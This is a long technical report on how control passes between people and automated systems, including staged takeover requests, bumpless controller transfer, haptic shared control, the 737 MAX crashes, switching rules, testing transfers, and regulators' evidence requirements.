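A request to take over can begin quietly and become more urgent, so that a person has time to prepare before they have to act. Schwarz and colleagues describe an earlier test-track study that used a request with four stages. The first was a tone and a message to prepare for manual control, and the last was a repeated urgent tone and a red instruction to turn the automation off. Drivers took an average of 17 seconds to respond to the staged request, compared with just over 2 seconds for a single urgent alert.

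The longer time is an advantage only if drivers use it to look around. Schwarz and colleagues' own results suggest that many drivers wait before taking over. Before a motorway exit, drivers got an informational message, then a cautionary one, then an urgent one, each lasting 10 seconds. Some took control after about 8 seconds, but the largest group did so after about 22, just after the urgent message began. They may have been watching the road by then, or finishing a trivia question that could earn them a bonus.

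The last stage therefore has to leave enough time for someone who ignored the earlier ones. Those earlier stages are more useful if the robot asks for a small action that helps the person understand the situation. The plant robot could use its first message to ask the operator to look at a marked spot on the map, and its second to ask which side of the hole has more room. An operator who has done both understands much of the situation before touching the joystick.

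A stage can also change the person's role. In *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested asking drivers to monitor the car without immediately taking full control. No transfer is needed if the problem passes, and the driver is already watching if it doesn't. This suits a problem that develops slowly, such as worsening dust in the plant, but a robot already sliding towards a hole should skip to the last stage or act alone.

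### Lessons from handoffs between people

Hospital doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift, and a poor handoff can leave the next doctor without a crucial fact. In 2014 Starmer and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on I-PASS, a handoff programme they had introduced at nine hospitals that train children's doctors. The outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing, and explains what might go wrong and what to do if it does. The receiving doctor repeats the main points so that the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

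In a comparison of 10,740 admissions before and after the change, medical errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm by 30 per cent. Spoken handoffs did not take significantly longer. The hospitals introduced training, a written template and observation of handoffs at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out that other improvements contributed.

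Doctors spent about two and a half minutes on each patient, far longer than a driver or robot operator usually has in an emergency. The full method would suit a planned change of operator at the plant. The outgoing operator could say that the robot is monitoring a leaking valve and explain what to do if the leak gets worse. The incoming operator could also arrive early and watch the screen, as the control-room operators Bainbridge described did.

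Repetition is the most useful part to borrow for an urgent transfer. The software could require the operator to tap the hazard on the map before it unlocks the joystick. If that takes two seconds, a slowed robot travels another 20 centimetres. A wrong tap would reveal a misunderstanding while the robot still has room to stop. However, tapping the right spot doesn't prove that the operator knows what to do about the hazard.

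### How much practice operators need

After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011, operators with very little training had to learn on the job how to take robots through doors and over rubble and stairs while wearing protective clothing. To find out how much training would be enough, Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, had 20 people operate a simulated rescue robot that could drive itself or follow a joystick. For 10 of them, only the operator could switch between the two modes, while for the other 10 the software could switch as well.

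Everyone trained for 20 to 25 minutes. To pass, they had to finish an obstacle course within a time limit and without a collision, while sensor noise disrupted the robot's self-driving and a second task distracted them. They then did the same search five times.

| Who could switch control | First run | Fifth run | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 290.8 s | 280.1 s | 273 s |
| Operator and software | 291.5 s | 281.6 s | 272 s |

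After about an hour and a quarter, the operators still had not caught up with the expert, who was one of the experimenters. The average improvement was under 4 per cent, but the differences between operators shrank much more. In the operator-only group, the standard deviation of the times fell from 23.8 seconds to 6.1. The smaller spread matters for a time budget because the team has to plan for slow operators as well as average ones.

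The study does not establish how many hours are enough, and a fast run does not necessarily mean a good takeover. Participants also knew that the noise and distraction would come, though not exactly when. In a real failure, surprise may be the hardest part, as it was for the crew of Air France 447.

The participants also got less manual practice than the timetable suggests. In the fifth run they let the robot drive itself for nearly four-fifths of the time and used the joystick for about a minute. The expert used the joystick for roughly two-fifths of the time. A team that counts only hours logged with a robot could therefore overestimate how well its operators can drive it manually.

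Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or using a simulator if that isn't possible. She says a simple simulator can teach basic behaviour, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so training should also cover general ways to diagnose faults. She advises against making the real automation fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it.

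The plant's operators could drive the robot by joystick for ten minutes at the start of each shift and handle an unannounced link failure in the simulator every month. Firefighters who might meet the robot only once a year won't keep up those skills. The team could give them two minutes with the panel when they collect their electronic tags at the gate, and design the panel so that a crew without that practice can still move the robot slowly out of the way.

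## Making the switch and handing control back

Once the firefighter is ready to steer the plant robot, the robot's software has to stop following its own commands and start following hers, and later do the reverse. University of Michigan's *It's the Transitions…!* (2019) notes that performance in aviation and other complex work tends to break down during transitions and abnormal conditions rather than routine operation. One purely mechanical cause is that the command to the motors can jump at the moment of the switch.

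### Why the command jumps

Many machines hold a steady speed, temperature or position with a proportional-integral controller, which adds two terms to get its command *u*:

*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + *I*

The error *e* is the gap between the target and the measured value, and *K*ₚ sets how strongly the controller reacts to it. The stored term *I* changes by *K*ᵢ*e* every second, so it accumulates past errors. If a robot keeps falling short of its target speed on a ramp, *I* grows until the motors push hard enough.

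Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person is driving the plant robot up a ramp at 60 per cent throttle while the controller is idle. The controller's stored term is still 35 from the level floor, and its error term is 10. If the software now switches the controller in, the command immediately drops from 60 to 45 per cent, and the robot may roll backwards. Setting the stored term to 50 just before the switch brings the total to 60 and prevents the drop. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. For controllers with no stored term, adjusting a fixed offset has the same effect, according to Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)*, a page for users of industrial controllers.

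The software can also keep the idle controller in step with the person all the time. Sala (2023), in *Controladores PID con “tracking mode”*, gives a formula with an extra tracking term:

*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + ∫ [*K*ᵢ*e* + *K*ₜ(*u*_person − *u*)] d*t*

While the person drives, the tracking term pulls *u* towards the person's command. If *K*ₜ is 2 per second, the 15-point gap in the example shrinks to about 2 points after one second and 0.3 after two. A small gap can remain because the error keeps adding to the stored term. If the error adds 1 point per second, the gap settles at half a point, which is too small to feel.

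Tracking matches the commands but not the goals behind them. Suppose the firefighter has been driving the robot past a casualty at 0.1 metres a second, and the controller's target is 0.5. Even after a perfectly bumpless switch, the robot speeds up beside the casualty. The software could prevent this by resetting the target to the current speed. On ISA Interchange, a blog about industrial automation, Brian Hrankowsky writes that nearly everyone in his plants uses the term "bumpless transfer" to include this step. The robot then stays at 0.1 metres a second until someone gives it a new target. That is safer, but the operator may want the robot at the valve while the firefighter wants it out of the passage, and adjusting the controller can't resolve that disagreement.

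### When the person's hand doesn't match the robot's

A robot can also jump when a person takes over. Many operators control a robot hand by moving their own, and the two are rarely in the same position at that moment. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a test in which a robot hand gripped a drill or a bread clip under software control, and an operator took over three times during each trial. When the robot immediately matched the operator's hand position, it often dropped the tool or let go of the drill's trigger. When it copied only the operator's movements since the takeover, it kept its grip in nearly all of the 30 trials per task.

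*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) expresses the same idea as a formula:

command = robot's pose at takeover + (person's pose now − person's pose at takeover)

Suppose a robot finger is bent 40 degrees and the operator's finger 10 degrees. Copying the operator directly would open the robot's finger by 30 degrees at once. With the formula, the first command is 40 degrees, and if the operator bends their finger another 5 degrees, the robot's finger goes to 45.

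With this method, the operator in the example can straighten their finger by only 10 degrees, so the robot's finger can open only to 30 degrees and may not be able to let go. The system in *EgoWild2Dex* (2026) reduces this problem by having the operator line up with the robot first. It switches control only when the differences in arm and hand position fall below fixed limits. Lining up takes time, so this approach suits a planned takeover better than an urgent one.

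### Switching at once, fading or sharing the wheel

An abrupt switch gives one party full control in a single step. It is simple, and both parties can easily tell who is in control, but a driver who is still getting used to the car gets no help. Designers can instead fade one source of commands out while the other fades in. One set-up in *I3L* (2026), a system that learns from people's corrections to a robot, moves from the software's command to the person's over two seconds. The length of a timed fade doesn't depend on how the person is doing, so it may end before they are ready.

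In haptic shared control, the person and the automation both push on the same wheel or stick, and its position determines what the machine does. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, describe a virtual spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle the automation has calculated:

torque = *K* × (automation's angle − actual angle)

The stiffness *K* determines how much authority the automation has. To use invented numbers, if the wheel is 10 degrees from the automation's angle, a stiffness of 0.05 newton metres per degree produces a gentle nudge of 0.5 newton metres. A stiffness of 1 produces 10 newton metres, which a driver would have to fight. Lowering *K* to zero over several seconds transfers control to the driver, who can feel which way the automation is steering and can still overpower it. Abbink and colleagues recount another group's comparison with horse riding,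 in which the horse mostly chooses the path on a loose rein and the rider tightens the reins to take more control.

In several studies that Abbink and colleagues reviewed, drivers sometimes fought the forces on the wheel because they wanted to take a different path. In one study, guidance improved lane keeping by at least 30 per cent, but drivers hit more objects placed in the lane because the wheel resisted when they tried to steer round them. The review also found that most studies compared haptic sharing with manual driving rather than with other kinds of automation, and usually assumed that the automation made no mistakes.

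Lv, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface*, had 26 people take over a real car from its autopilot at 36 kilometres an hour in a test area. In one method, the autopilot's steering force faded at a fixed rate. In the other, the wheel guided drivers firmly at first and then made only slight corrections as they regained control. After the takeover request, drivers took an average of about 8 seconds to reach stable steering with the fixed fade and 4.4 seconds with the adaptive guidance. At the test speed, a car travels about 36 metres in the time saved. The researchers did not test emergencies.

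In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) did test a dangerous situation, though in a simulator. The automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and 24 drivers had to correct it. They tried haptic sharing and a "traded" mode, in which the automation stopped steering completely as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque to the wheel.

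| Measure | Haptic sharing compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction to the failure | Faster, by 1.3 standard deviations |
| Driver's strongest steering force | Lower, by 0.6 standard deviations |
| Shortest time to collision | Longer, by 0.35 standard deviations |
| Driver and automation steering against each other | No clear difference |
| Jerkiness of the car's path | No clear difference |

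The researchers detected reactions differently in the two modes, so part of the large difference in reaction time may come from the measurement. They also expected haptic sharing to make the car's path smoother, but it didn't. Their versions of both modes were deliberately simple, and they treat the results as preliminary.

Sharing control can also overload a driver. In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021) tested a shared takeover with 32 drivers and found that it improved safety overall. But when another vehicle braked suddenly, the differences between drivers grew, mainly because some of them found the shared wheel mentally demanding. They had to deal with the hazard and an unfamiliar force at the same time. Teams that use haptic sharing should therefore let people practise with it beforehand. *An Adaptive Transition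 Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) proposes adjusting the transfer to the driver's performance in real time. This worked better than conventional methods in simulations but has not yet been tested with human drivers.

### When the average hits the obstacle

Some systems mix the two parties' commands in software instead of through forces on a wheel. The usual formula is a weighted average:

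*u* = *αu*_person + (1 − *α*)*u*_robot

*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) describes this linear blending as a standard method, especially for powered wheelchairs. The robot in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) used a constant *α* of 0.5, so the operator and the software had equal influence.

Averaging two safe commands can cause a collision. Suppose a crate stands directly in front of the plant robot. The firefighter steers 20 degrees left and the software steers 20 degrees right. Either command would miss the crate, but averaging them with equal weights sends the robot straight into it. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) reports a proof that linear blending can turn two safe inputs into a collision even when nothing around the robot moves. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating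 Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) later confirmed this in simulation, where such collisions occurred even when the simulated human steered almost perfectly.

A timed fade passes through the same dangerous average. If *α* rises steadily from 0 to 1 over two seconds, the robot's heading swings from 20 degrees right to 20 degrees left. The robot points at the crate for the middle second and, at 0.5 metres a second, travels half a metre towards it. With a slower fade, it would travel further towards the crate.

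The software should therefore check that both commands pass the obstacle on the same side before it blends them. If they don't, whoever has authority over the tracks should choose the side, and the robot should stop if there is no time to find out. Abbink and colleagues describe a haptic version for cars. When an object appears ahead, the steering wheel becomes less stiff around the angle that leads into the object, so the driver can turn more easily either way. Once the driver picks a side, the system helps steer around the object. In a simulator, this reduced crashes, and drivers responded at least a tenth of a second sooner than without guidance.

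### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to keep it up. Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like an older 737. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, concentrates on the first crash, Lion Air flight 610, whose crew had never heard of MCAS.

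A faulty sensor on the left side made the captain's control column shake from take-off, a warning that normally means the aircraft is about to stall. Other alerts followed. MCAS uses the same sensor and can act only when the flaps on the wings are up. When the crew raised them, MCAS began to push the nose down. Each time it did, the captain used a switch on his control column to move the stabiliser back, which kept the aircraft flying through 21 activations in a row.

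The captain then asked the first officer to take the controls, but did not mention that he had been repeatedly correcting the stabiliser. The aircraft was flying normally at the handover, so there was no jolt. But the first officer did not use the switch enough to counter MCAS, and the aircraft dived into the sea. A warning from the captain would have told the first officer that he needed to keep correcting the stabiliser. Nobody can know whether it would have saved the flight, and the captain may not have been fully aware of how much he was correcting.

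### Mode errors

The design also made the aircraft's behaviour hard to predict. On a 737, pulling back on the column normally stops the electric motor from moving the stabiliser to push the nose down, even when the autopilot is commanding the movement. Boeing disabled this feature while MCAS was acting, because a pilot might already be pulling back when MCAS needed to work. The pilots could not tell which system was pushing the nose down, so they could not tell whether their natural reaction of pulling back would stop it.

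Barshi and colleagues classify this as a mode error, in which someone misjudges what a machine will do or how it will respond because they don't know which state it is in. They suggest that designers formally model how the machine behaves and compare that model with what its users will believe. Wherever the same action has different results for reasons the user can't see, the designers should add a clear indicator or an alert, or train people to expect the difference. Knowledge alone may not be enough, since the crew of the second aircraft had supposedly learned about MCAS and how to disable it.

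The plant robot could cause a similar error. If the operator pushes the joystick forward while the robot is driving itself, the software might ignore the command, blend it with its own or hand over control. An operator who expects a handover but gets blended commands will push harder, then be surprised when the software gives up control and the robot lurches forward. Pushing the joystick should have the same effect every time, and the software should display a message whenever it ignores a command.

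### Ranking the reasons to switch

Conflicts over control are also common when an operator and a robot's software can both start a transfer. The earlier switcher that compared a robot's progress with a route planner's had this problem whenever the operator left the planned route on purpose. In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022) gave the software two more kinds of information. A webcam tracked the operator's head to estimate whether they were looking at the screen, and a program inferred where the operator was taking the robot from its direction and its distance to each possible goal.

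The software then applied the following rules in order of priority.

| Priority | Situation | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator looking away, robot driving itself | Leaves the robot in control |
| 2 | Operator looking away, joystick mode, robot moving | Takes control |
| 3 | Operator looking away, joystick mode, not exploring | Takes control |
| 4 | Operator exploring something with the joystick | Leaves the operator in control |
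| 5 | Progress close to the plan | Changes nothing |
| 6 | Progress far behind the plan, robot not reversing | Switches control to the other party |
| 7 | Progress far behind the plan, robot reversing | Changes nothing |

The old switcher had only the last three rules. With the new rules, an operator who stops to examine a hazard keeps control under the fourth rule, so the software never reaches the sixth. Thirteen people tried both versions on a simulated disaster site, where they had to search two areas and were sometimes distracted by a puzzle.

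| Average per run | Old switcher | New switcher |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by the experimenters | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Conflicts reported by the participants | 9.00 | 3.85 |
| Switches started by the software | 11.62 | 5.54 |
| All switches | 28.15 | 16.38 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Time | 283 s | 272 s |

The fall in conflicts is more convincing because the two counts agree well. Ten people had no collisions with the new switcher, compared with five with the old one. Panagopoulos and colleagues call the fall in collisions statistically significant but print a *p*-value of 0.23, which would not be significant. This is probably a misprint, because their test statistic corresponds to about 0.023. Time and workload did not change significantly.

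Even with the new rules, the operator and the software conflicted about once a minute. The first rule also leaves the robot in control when it is driving itself badly and the operator is looking away, which makes sense only if the robot can stop by itself.

Panagopoulos and colleagues mention two other ways to prevent such struggles. In one, a transfer goes ahead only if the party that did not propose it agrees. In the other, the person and the software negotiate, and each gives way as time passes. Requiring agreement prevents struggles over control, but it also means an operator who has collapsed can block a transfer by not answering.

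### Do people trust a robot that can take control?

An operator who doesn't trust the software may take control back as soon as the software switches it. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) return to the 20 people in the study of operator training. These people also rated their trust after each of five runs with the simulated rescue robot. In one group only the operator could switch control, and in the other the software could too.

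| Average rating out of 5 | Operator only: first run | Operator only: fifth run | Both: first run | Both: fifth run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | 4.35 | 4.55 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Trust in oneself | 4.15 | 4.7 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| Mutual understanding with the robot | 4.25 | 4.7 | 4.15 | 4.8 |

The increases in ratings were statistically significant only in the group where both the person and the robot could switch control. The researchers suggest that people get to know a robot better when it takes the initiative. But ratings rose nearly as much in the other group, and each group had only ten people, so the results don't show that sharing the initiative builds trust faster. In the group where both could switch, people who felt they and the robot understood each other finished sooner and started fewer switches themselves.

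The study also measured locus of control, which is how far people believe their own actions determine what happens in their lives. When only the operator could switch, those who believed this most strongly trusted the robot less. No such link appeared when the software could switch too. The researchers think that people who feel solely responsible may be reluctant to hand a job over, and may never see how well the robot does it. High trust is useful only if the robot is reliable, however. None of the participants scored low on locus of control, and the researchers looked for many links, so this one could be due to chance.

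### Handing control back to the robot

People often hesitate to return control. Chiou and colleagues cite an experiment by Desai and others in which operators changed modes when the robot's assistance became unreliable, then waited longer to change back after it had recovered. Waiting can be sensible, because a fault that has just disappeared may return. The team can build this caution into a five-step procedure.

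1. **Update the robot's picture of the world.** The robot may be in a different place, and the person may have moved things. The software should discard its old plan and make a new one from what its sensors detect now.
2. **Confirm the goal.** The robot shows where it intends to go and what it will do there, and a person with the authority to choose the task confirms or changes it.
3. **Check that the cause of the transfer has gone.** If a blocked camera caused it, the camera should pass a test first.
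4. **Confirm who is in control.** The person keeps control until the software reports that it is ready, and everyone involved then gets the same message.
5. **Watch for a relapse.** The robot drives slowly at first, and someone stays ready to take over again.

*I3L* shows how the first step works on a real robot arm. When the operator lets go, the software discards its existing plans and requests a new one based on the current sensor readings. The robot arm holds still until the new plan arrives. The operator's commands remain in force during the release, so the arm is never without a controller. The operator steers the robot by moving a second "leader" arm. Before the leader arm's motors start to hold it, the software sets its target to its actual position so that it doesn't jump in the operator's hands.

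A good plan can become dangerous once it is out of date. Suppose the plant robot was about to drive 3 metres forward and turn left into a side corridor when the firefighter took over and moved it 2 metres back. If the software resumed the old plan from the new position, the robot would turn left 2 metres too early, into a wall.

For the fourth step, the rescue robot in the trust study announced each switch with the sound an aircraft makes when its autopilot disconnects, a synthetic voice naming the new mode, and a message on the screen. The plant robot also needs a light on its body, because the firefighter can't see the operator's screen.

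When she presses "finished", the operator may still be out of reach. She can't confirm the inspection plan in the operator's place, so nobody can complete the second step. The robot should then lock its tracks where she left it and show on the panel that nobody is driving. Once the link has worked for ten seconds, the operator's screen should show where the robot is, what she did with it and the task it had before, with a button to accept control.

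### Preventing rapid back-and-forth

If the measurement that triggers a transfer hovers around its threshold, control can pass back and forth every few seconds. Suppose the software gives the operator control when the quality of the radio link is above 50 per cent and takes it back when the quality falls below that. If five successive readings are 52, 48, 51, 49 and 53 per cent, control changes hands four times. An operator who needs 12 seconds to understand the situation never has control for long enough to use it.

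One remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for taking control and offering it back. If the software takes control below 40 per cent and offers it back only above 60, none of these five readings causes a switch. However, the operator can't tell from a reading of 50 per cent who is in control, because that depends on whether the quality was last below 40 or above 60. Hysteresis therefore reduces switching but makes a mode error more likely unless the screen clearly shows who is in control.

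The team can also set a minimum holding time. If the operator needs 12 seconds to understand the situation, a holding time of 20 seconds leaves at least 8 seconds of informed steering. The wrong party may be in control during that time, so the robot should move slowly. At 0.1 metres a second, it would travel at most 2 metres. The holding time should apply only when the software transfers control to improve progress. It should never delay an emergency stop, automatic braking at the edge of the hole, or a takeover by a person with the authority to make one.

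The traded mode that George and colleagues tested had this kind of asymmetry. The driver got the wheel immediately, but the automation returned gradually, and only after the driver's steering torque had stayed below 0.2 newton metres for more than a second. On a straight road, though, a driver who still means to steer may hardly push on the wheel for several seconds, and the automation would return without the driver having decided to hand over control. Similarly, the firefighter's authority at the plant's panel lapses if she leaves it for ten seconds. If she has only turned round to help lift the casualty, the robot should stay where it is until someone accepts control.

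## Testing whether transfers are smooth

The plant team has designed every step of a transfer, but it has to run some transfers to find out whether they are smooth. A log entry such as "manual mode on" is weak evidence, because it records only what the software switched. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) classifies driving by what the driver and the automation are actually doing, rather than what they should be doing. A driver who should be watching the road but has fallen asleep therefore counts as not monitoring. The plant team should likewise record what people and robots actually do during each test.

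### Scoring one transfer

Suppose the radio link is working and the robot detects the hole. It slows to 0.1 metres a second and prompts the operator to steer around the hole, while the firefighter stands in the passage behind the robot. All the limits and results in this example are invented.

| Measure | Definition | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning margin | Time budget minus the time the operator needed to get ready | At least 10 s | 50 − 18 = 32 s |
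| Control gap | Time the robot moves with nobody effectively in control | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| Peak deviation | Greatest distance from the safe path | 30 cm | 25 cm |
| Time to stable control | Time from the switch until speed and heading settle within set limits for at least 5 s | 30 s | 22 s |
| Reversals | Transfers undone within 20 s | None | None |
| Conflicts | Time the operator and the software give opposing commands | 2 s | 1.5 s |
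| Knowing who is in control | Correct answers straight after the switch | Everyone | Operator right, firefighter wrong |

The firefighter thought the robot was still driving itself, because the light on its body faces forwards and she was behind it. She might step closer, expecting the robot to wait for her, just as the operator backs it up to get round the hole. The transfer fails, although it passed six of the seven checks. An average score would hide this failure, so the team should require every transfer to meet every limit. A second light on the back of the robot may fix the problem.

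The control gap arose because the software stopped driving as soon as the operator accepted control, instead of waiting for the operator's first command. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that sometimes neither the driver nor the automation controls the car, but they don't count this as a driving state because nobody is driving. A robot standing still with its tracks locked has no control gap, since its software is still holding the brakes.

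Asking the operator questions during a test can change the result, because an operator who has to say what lies ahead before taking the joystick will look more carefully than usual. The team could ask in a random third of the runs and check whether transfers go worse in the others.

### Building the test set

Lu and colleagues sort transfers of control between a driver and a car into six types, based on whether the transfer is necessary, who starts it and who has control afterwards. A test set made up only of takeover requests covers just one type, in which the automation starts the transfer and the driver ends up in control. Testing all six types would still not be enough for the plant, because they involve a single driver and leave out failed attempts. The team also needs tests in which control passes between people and tests in which the robot should refuse the transfer.

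| Test | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Inject a fault | Freeze the distance sensor's readings while the robot is moving | The software notices and stops trusting the sensor |
| Cut the link | Cut it for 4 seconds, then for 6, at different distances from the hole | Only the longer cut moves control of the tracks to the robot |
| Remove the operator | Call the operator out of the room without telling anyone else | The second operator gets a call |
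| Replace the operator | Seat a colleague at the screen without a new login | The colleague doesn't inherit the operator's permissions |
| Give an order from the wrong role | Have a visitor in a reflective jacket tell the robot to open a valve | The robot refuses and nothing moves |
| Combine failures | Restore the link with an old picture while the firefighter is steering | She keeps control of the tracks |
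| Make many robots ask at once | Send requests from 40 simulated robots to two operators | The operators answer the urgent requests in time |

The team can paint the hole on the floor so that a failed test doesn't wreck the robot.

The number of tests grows quickly when disturbances are combined. Eight disturbances give 28 pairs and 56 groups of three. At 20 minutes a run, testing every pair once takes about 9 hours, and testing every group of three takes about 19. The order matters too, since losing the link before the operator collapses differs from losing it afterwards. The team can test all the pairs and choose which larger groups to test by how much harm they could do.

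The test with many robots needs real staff and real telephones. During the San Francisco power cut, city dispatchers spent much of their time on hold, which a simulation of only the cars' requests would not have revealed.

### What the DARPA challenges showed

The US defence research agency DARPA has deliberately disrupted communications between robots and their operators. In the 2015 finals of its Robotics Challenge, 23 teams sent robots through eight disaster tasks, such as driving a vehicle, opening a valve and climbing stairs. The Robot Report says DARPA gave the operators a slow, delayed and intermittent connection, and only three teams completed all eight tasks. Communications of the ACM reports that the organisers also degraded the connection in the 2013 trials.

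The time limit made the poor connection matter more. Operators could have moved the robot one joint at a time, but IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* notes that this would have taken hours, and they had less than 60 minutes. Each team therefore had to decide how much to leave to the robot, and MIT's team left almost everything to it. According to Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session*, a person might click on the right tool in a picture and the robot would do the rest, even though more frequent help might have been quicker.

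In *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) studied 20 of the teams, watching the operators in their control rooms and the robots on the course. Teams tended to do better when they balanced the operator's abilities with the robot's and combined data from several sensors. But the teams also had different robots, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either choice. Norton and colleagues measured attempts, time and critical incidents, which show how well a team did its tasks but not how smoothly control passed between operator and robot.

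In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, one person supervised each team's robots as they searched tunnels and caves. The robots routinely lost contact because rock blocked their radio signals. They dropped relays behind them and kept exploring when out of range. In the final, the two best teams each found 23 of 40 hidden objects.

Both contests are good precedents for cutting the link during a test, because they made teams plan for lost communication instead of treating it as a rare fault. But the operators knew their connection would be poor, and neither contest tested what happens when a stranger in front of the robot needs to take control of it.

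### Surprise, simulators and rare events

People who sign up for a study of takeovers expect a takeover. The plant team can hide one in a long, uneventful shift, but it can properly surprise each person only once or twice. Simulators allow dangerous tests, but people may act differently when they know they can't get hurt. Lu and colleagues also warn that results depend heavily on the automation, the traffic and the instructions given to participants.

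There is little evidence from real roads on cars that let drivers look away until they are alerted to take over. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) found that only Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW had sold such cars. In the United States, only Mercedes offered one as of April 2025, in two states and at up to 40 miles an hour. The paper reports that there is no generally accepted threshold for a safe takeover time, and it calls for more research into the quality of takeovers as well as their speed.

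Because crashes are rare, researchers also look for warning signs that occur more often. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission paper that tested two such signs on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832 at telling crashes from normal driving. Such measures can identify transfers worth examining, but they don't show whether the person understood the situation.

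### What 3,000 clean transfers prove

Suppose the team runs 3,000 independent transfers and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest rate still compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000

The team can therefore claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A fleet that makes 500 transfers a day could still have a failure every two days. A single failure in the 3,000 runs would weaken the claim to about 1 in 630. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 transfers without a failure.

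The claim also covers only the conditions the team tested. If 2,900 of the transfers took place in clear corridors and 100 in smoke, the team can claim only that fewer than about 3 per cent fail in smoke.

The transfers must also be independent, which is hard to achieve with people. If 30 operators each do 100 transfers, someone who misreads the panel once will probably do it again. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of runs by

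1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of runs per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's runs are, from 0 to 1. With an invented *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9. The 3,000 transfers then count as only about 275, which supports a failure rate below about 1 in 90. It is therefore better to recruit more people than to have the same people repeat the test.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

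Companies that test self-driving cars in California used to report disengagements, the occasions when a car left autonomous mode. The California DMV dropped these reports from its 2026 rules because they included routine and precautionary deactivations and revealed little about safety. Companies also counted disengagements differently, because the old definition covered takeovers needed for safe operation and each company judged for itself which takeovers qualified.

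Suppose test drivers at two companies each take control from the car 50 times in 100,000 miles. One company reports all 50. The other replays each case in a simulator and reports only the 5 in which the car would have hit something. The second company looks ten times safer even if the cars are identical. A low count may also mean that the drivers waited too long to take control.

The new rules require a report when a test driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the software from driving reliably. The California DMV says stakeholders asked for this change to avoid reporting routine events. The new count should be easier to interpret, but it may miss cases where the software was working as designed and the driver stepped in just before it made a mistake. Neither the old count nor the new one measures how well the driver took over.

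### What regulators ask to see

The UN rules for self-driving vehicles and California's new rules both rely on a safety case. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN rules also require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system and show that their test environments are credible. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) reports that California's rules also set a minimum distance.

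| Evidence | UN rules | California rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before approval | Simulation, track tests and real-world trials | 50,000 test miles in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles |
| Readiness of people | The system checks that the fallback user is ready | Companies describe how they train remote staff |
| In service | Continuous monitoring and reporting | Reports of system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and mileage |

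The check on the fallback user that AUTOCRYPT describes comes closest to testing whether a transfer is smooth. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal from Canada, several European countries and the European Transport Safety Council that would strengthen this check by requiring that the user has already responded appropriately to the transfer.

Meeting California's mileage rule is weaker evidence of smooth transfers than it sounds. If a car hands over control once every 1,000 miles, the required 50,000 miles would include only 50 transfers. Even if none of them failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

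California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires more detail about remote staff. A safety case description must give their response times, the average and maximum signal delays, and the tests that show the system can cope with those delays. It must also explain how the company tests its plans for incidents, for example with simulations, dry runs or tabletop exercises. Tabletop exercises, however, are unlikely to reveal problems such as callers waiting on hold for most of an hour.

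Police can send an autonomous vehicle's manufacturer a notice of an alleged traffic violation. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to respond, according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

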